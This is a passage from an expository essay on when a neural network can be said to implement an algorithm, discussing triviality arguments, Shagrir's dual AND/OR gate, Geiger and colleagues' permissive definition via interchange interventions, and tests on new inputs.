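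Schiller rules out adjusting the device after the exchange, since the constraint might then exclude nothing. An interchange intervention in a network makes this kind of exchange when the base and the source have the same value of the variable. The alignment map must therefore stay fixed, and researchers should test it on swaps they did not use to fit it. Otherwise, they can build the right result for each swap into the map beforehand, as with the list of five corrections in the two-neuron network. Schiller does not prove that every trivial system fails the test. The test compares states, not their locations, so a variable spread over many neurons can pass it.

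Matthias Scheutz's 2001 proposal, which Shagrir summarises, restricts the groups more directly by requiring an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, to supply them in advance. We then describe the system's complete causal structure in terms of those groups. The system implements a simpler automaton only if every system with that complete structure would also implement the automaton. A comparable rule for networks would be to choose the neurons or a trained dictionary of features before proposing an algorithm.

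Shagrir objects that a theory of mind cannot choose its groups by appealing to someone's purposes, although computer scientists may. Interpretability researchers are closer to the computer scientists, because they can look up which operations the architecture performs. But knowing the operations helps less in the residual stream, where the architecture does not single out any coordinates.

### A local gate with two functions

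Even if we know exactly which component holds a variable, we may not know which algorithm the variable belongs to. Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, 0–2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If "1" means above 5 volts | If "1" means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 2.5 volts | 0–2.5 volts | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
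| Both between 2.5 and 5 volts | 2.5–5 volts | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| One above 5 volts, one below 2.5 | 2.5–5 volts | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Both above 5 volts | 5–10 volts | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

This gate computes AND if the boundary is at 5 volts and OR if it is at 2.5 volts. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND with either boundary. Alternating the two kinds of gate produces a chain that implements both AND-AND-AND-AND and AND-OR-AND-OR at the same time. Each gate is completely local, and Scheutz's rule accepts both descriptions because the full three-level behaviour entails both.

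The gate's connections may favour one description. If its output drives a motor that starts at 2.5 volts, OR is the more natural choice. But as Shagrir points out, another device might move slowly between 2.5 and 5 volts and quickly above that, so the ambiguity would return.

Both descriptions of the gate are correct, so this case differs from the false matches. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, as long as it doesn't implement every computation. Requiring local supports therefore can't guarantee a unique algorithm, but that alone is no reason to reject the requirement.

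### The argument for making locality part of the definition

To show that small, local supports are part of what implementation means, one would need something like the following four premises.

1. Implementing a particular algorithm must be an achievement that most systems lack.
2. A system implements an algorithm only if it has an independent part for each variable.
3. In a neural network, parts are independent only if they consist of separate neurons.
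4. Each part must be small.

The premise that implementation must be nontrivial is reasonable if we want the claim "this network implements this algorithm" to be informative about the network. Geiger and colleagues resist this premise. They accept a definition under which almost every network implements almost every algorithm, and ask separately which implementations explain the network's behaviour. Their position is consistent, but their definition rarely distinguishes networks that implement an algorithm from those that don't, which is what Chalmers wanted a definition to do.

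The demand for independent parts has the most support. It rules out the input memory, and Chalmers and Sprevak both endorse a version of it. One objection is that being able to change each variable separately might be enough, even if no recognisable part of the system corresponds to each one. Another is that, under superposition, a strict demand for independence would reject variables that the network uses, as in the earlier example of three features in two neurons.

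The claim that independence requires separate neurons is much weaker. Radio signals at different frequencies can vary independently in the same physical region, and so can variables carried along perpendicular directions in the same neurons. If the neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis, that is a good reason to examine them first, but it doesn't rule out a real variable carried by many of them.

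None of the philosophical arguments here supports a limit on how many neurons a variable can occupy. Suppose two networks hold the same variable, one in five neurons and the other in 500, and respond in the same way to every swap. It is hard to see why only the first would implement the algorithm. A computer with larger memory cells can still run the same program. A match in a small set of neurons is less likely to be due to chance, but this only makes it better evidence that the network implements the algorithm. If any part of locality belongs in the definition, it is some form of independence between variables.

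### A permissive definition

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as "abstraction-under-translation". A network implements an algorithm if some alignment map, or translation, makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, which may be only linear ones or all of them. They are inclined to accept the definition whichever class of translations is permitted.

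They test this view on a circuit for hierarchical equality that most people would not describe as using the standard algorithm. It has two intermediate gates:

- D₁ is true when a equals b;
- D₂ is true when (a = b) = (c = d), which is already the final answer.

The output copies D₂, and nothing reads D₁. The standard algorithm instead has the variables B₁ (a = b) and B₂ (c = d). In this circuit, D₁ computes B₁, but no gate computes B₂. B₂ exists only as a function of D₁ and D₂, and is true exactly when they have the same value.

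| Input | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ = D₁ | B₂ = (D₁ = D₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | true | true | true | true | yes |
| AABC | true | false | true | false | no |
| ABCC | false | false | false | true | no |
| ABCD | false | true | false | false | yes |

We can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂, so the translation is invertible. It also passes interchange interventions. For example, if the base is AABC and the source is ABCD, replacing B₁ in the base with its value from the source gives B₁ = false and B₂ = false. Translating back gives D₁ = false and D₂ = true, so the circuit answers "yes", as the algorithm does.

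These interventions are less direct than they appear, because each one replaces part of the circuit's mechanism. To set B₂ to true for every input, we must make D₂ a copy of D₁. To set B₁ to true, we must fix D₁ at true and make D₂ compute whether c equals d. Changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output.

A rule against variables sharing gates rejects this match, because B₂ depends on both gates and B₁ already uses one. A limit of two gates per variable would not reject it, but restricting the translation to linear functions would. If the base is AABC and the source is ABCC, replacing B₁ must change D₂ from false to true. If the base is AABB and the source is ABCD, it must change D₂ from true to false. In both cases, the only difference between the gate values of the base and the source is that D₁ is true in the base and false in the source, so a linear translation would have to change D₂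 by the same amount in the same direction. In this example, the linear restriction therefore excludes the same match as the rule against sharing gates, but it would still allow variables spread over many neurons.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless count the circuit as implementing the algorithm, if we allow the translation, because we can use the algorithm as a guide to controlling the circuit. It correctly predicts the result of every intervention on B₁ and B₂, and we can change one variable without changing the other. They likewise see triviality theorems as instructions for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we choose.

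They do not claim that every implementation is a good explanation. They think it would be hard to ask for more than this kind of control if we cared only about one fixed system on one completely specified set of inputs. But we have usually observed only a sample of the system's behaviour, and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. The task may also have no precise boundary. In these cases, they would use stricter translations, which may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

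Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "implement". Two people may expect exactly the same behaviour from the two-gate circuit, even if one thinks it does not implement the algorithm and the other thinks it does but that the algorithm explains it badly. It is more useful to ask which restrictions pick out matches between algorithm and network that help us predict something new.

### Simple translations

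Instead of requiring locality, we could prefer simple alignment maps. This preference counts against the bucket, whose sorting device needs an entry for every pattern of ripples, and against the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof. It counts less against the two-gate circuit, whose translation needs only one extra logic gate. By contrast, even a linear map can need a long description, since specifying a single direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons takes 4,095 numbers. If we measured simplicity by the length of the description, we might accept the dubious circuit and reject a variable that a language model really uses.

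The algorithm's simplicity also matters. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the standard algorithm, except that it mistakes one pair of different objects for equal ones. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly, while the standard algorithm would match it only approximately, so choosing the match with the highest IIA would favour the algorithm with the exception. Yet the standard algorithm may give the better explanation, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented that pair.

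We have some reason to expect simple algorithms in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that both people and networks learn in ways that favour compressed descriptions, and that algorithmic structure appears as a network stops memorising examples and starts to generalise. This supports treating simplicity as evidence about what training is likely to produce, but not as a condition that every implementation must meet.

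### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Another alternative is to test whether a match extends to inputs that weren't used to find it. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the standard algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also solve the task with arrows. A failure would suggest that the original variable represented something narrower than "these two are the same".

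Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they used unseen names. The test distinguished a trained language model from a random one, which a size limit could not have done.

New inputs of a familiar kind are often too easy a test. In the task with six objects, flexible maps matched each network to the wrong algorithm even on new interventions, and the false gender variable worked on new sentence pairs. A convincing test should change something the algorithm doesn't depend on, such as the names or the language, not just draw more examples from the same source.

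A match that fails on new inputs may still be correct within a limited range. For example, the attention heads that carried the criterion for choosing an item from a list worked for types of object and people's professions but not for rhymes. These heads may hold the criterion for some requests while other components handle the rest.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that located an algorithm's variables in a model to help predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The method helped on variants that could confuse other prediction methods. Roughly, the model succeeded when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used.

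Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, which can combine any number of neurons. A variable can therefore be useful for prediction without being confined to a small set of neurons. The result does not show whether local variables would predict better. To find out, researchers could compare local and distributed matches that have the same IIA on familiar inputs and check which better predict the model's answers when the currency changes.
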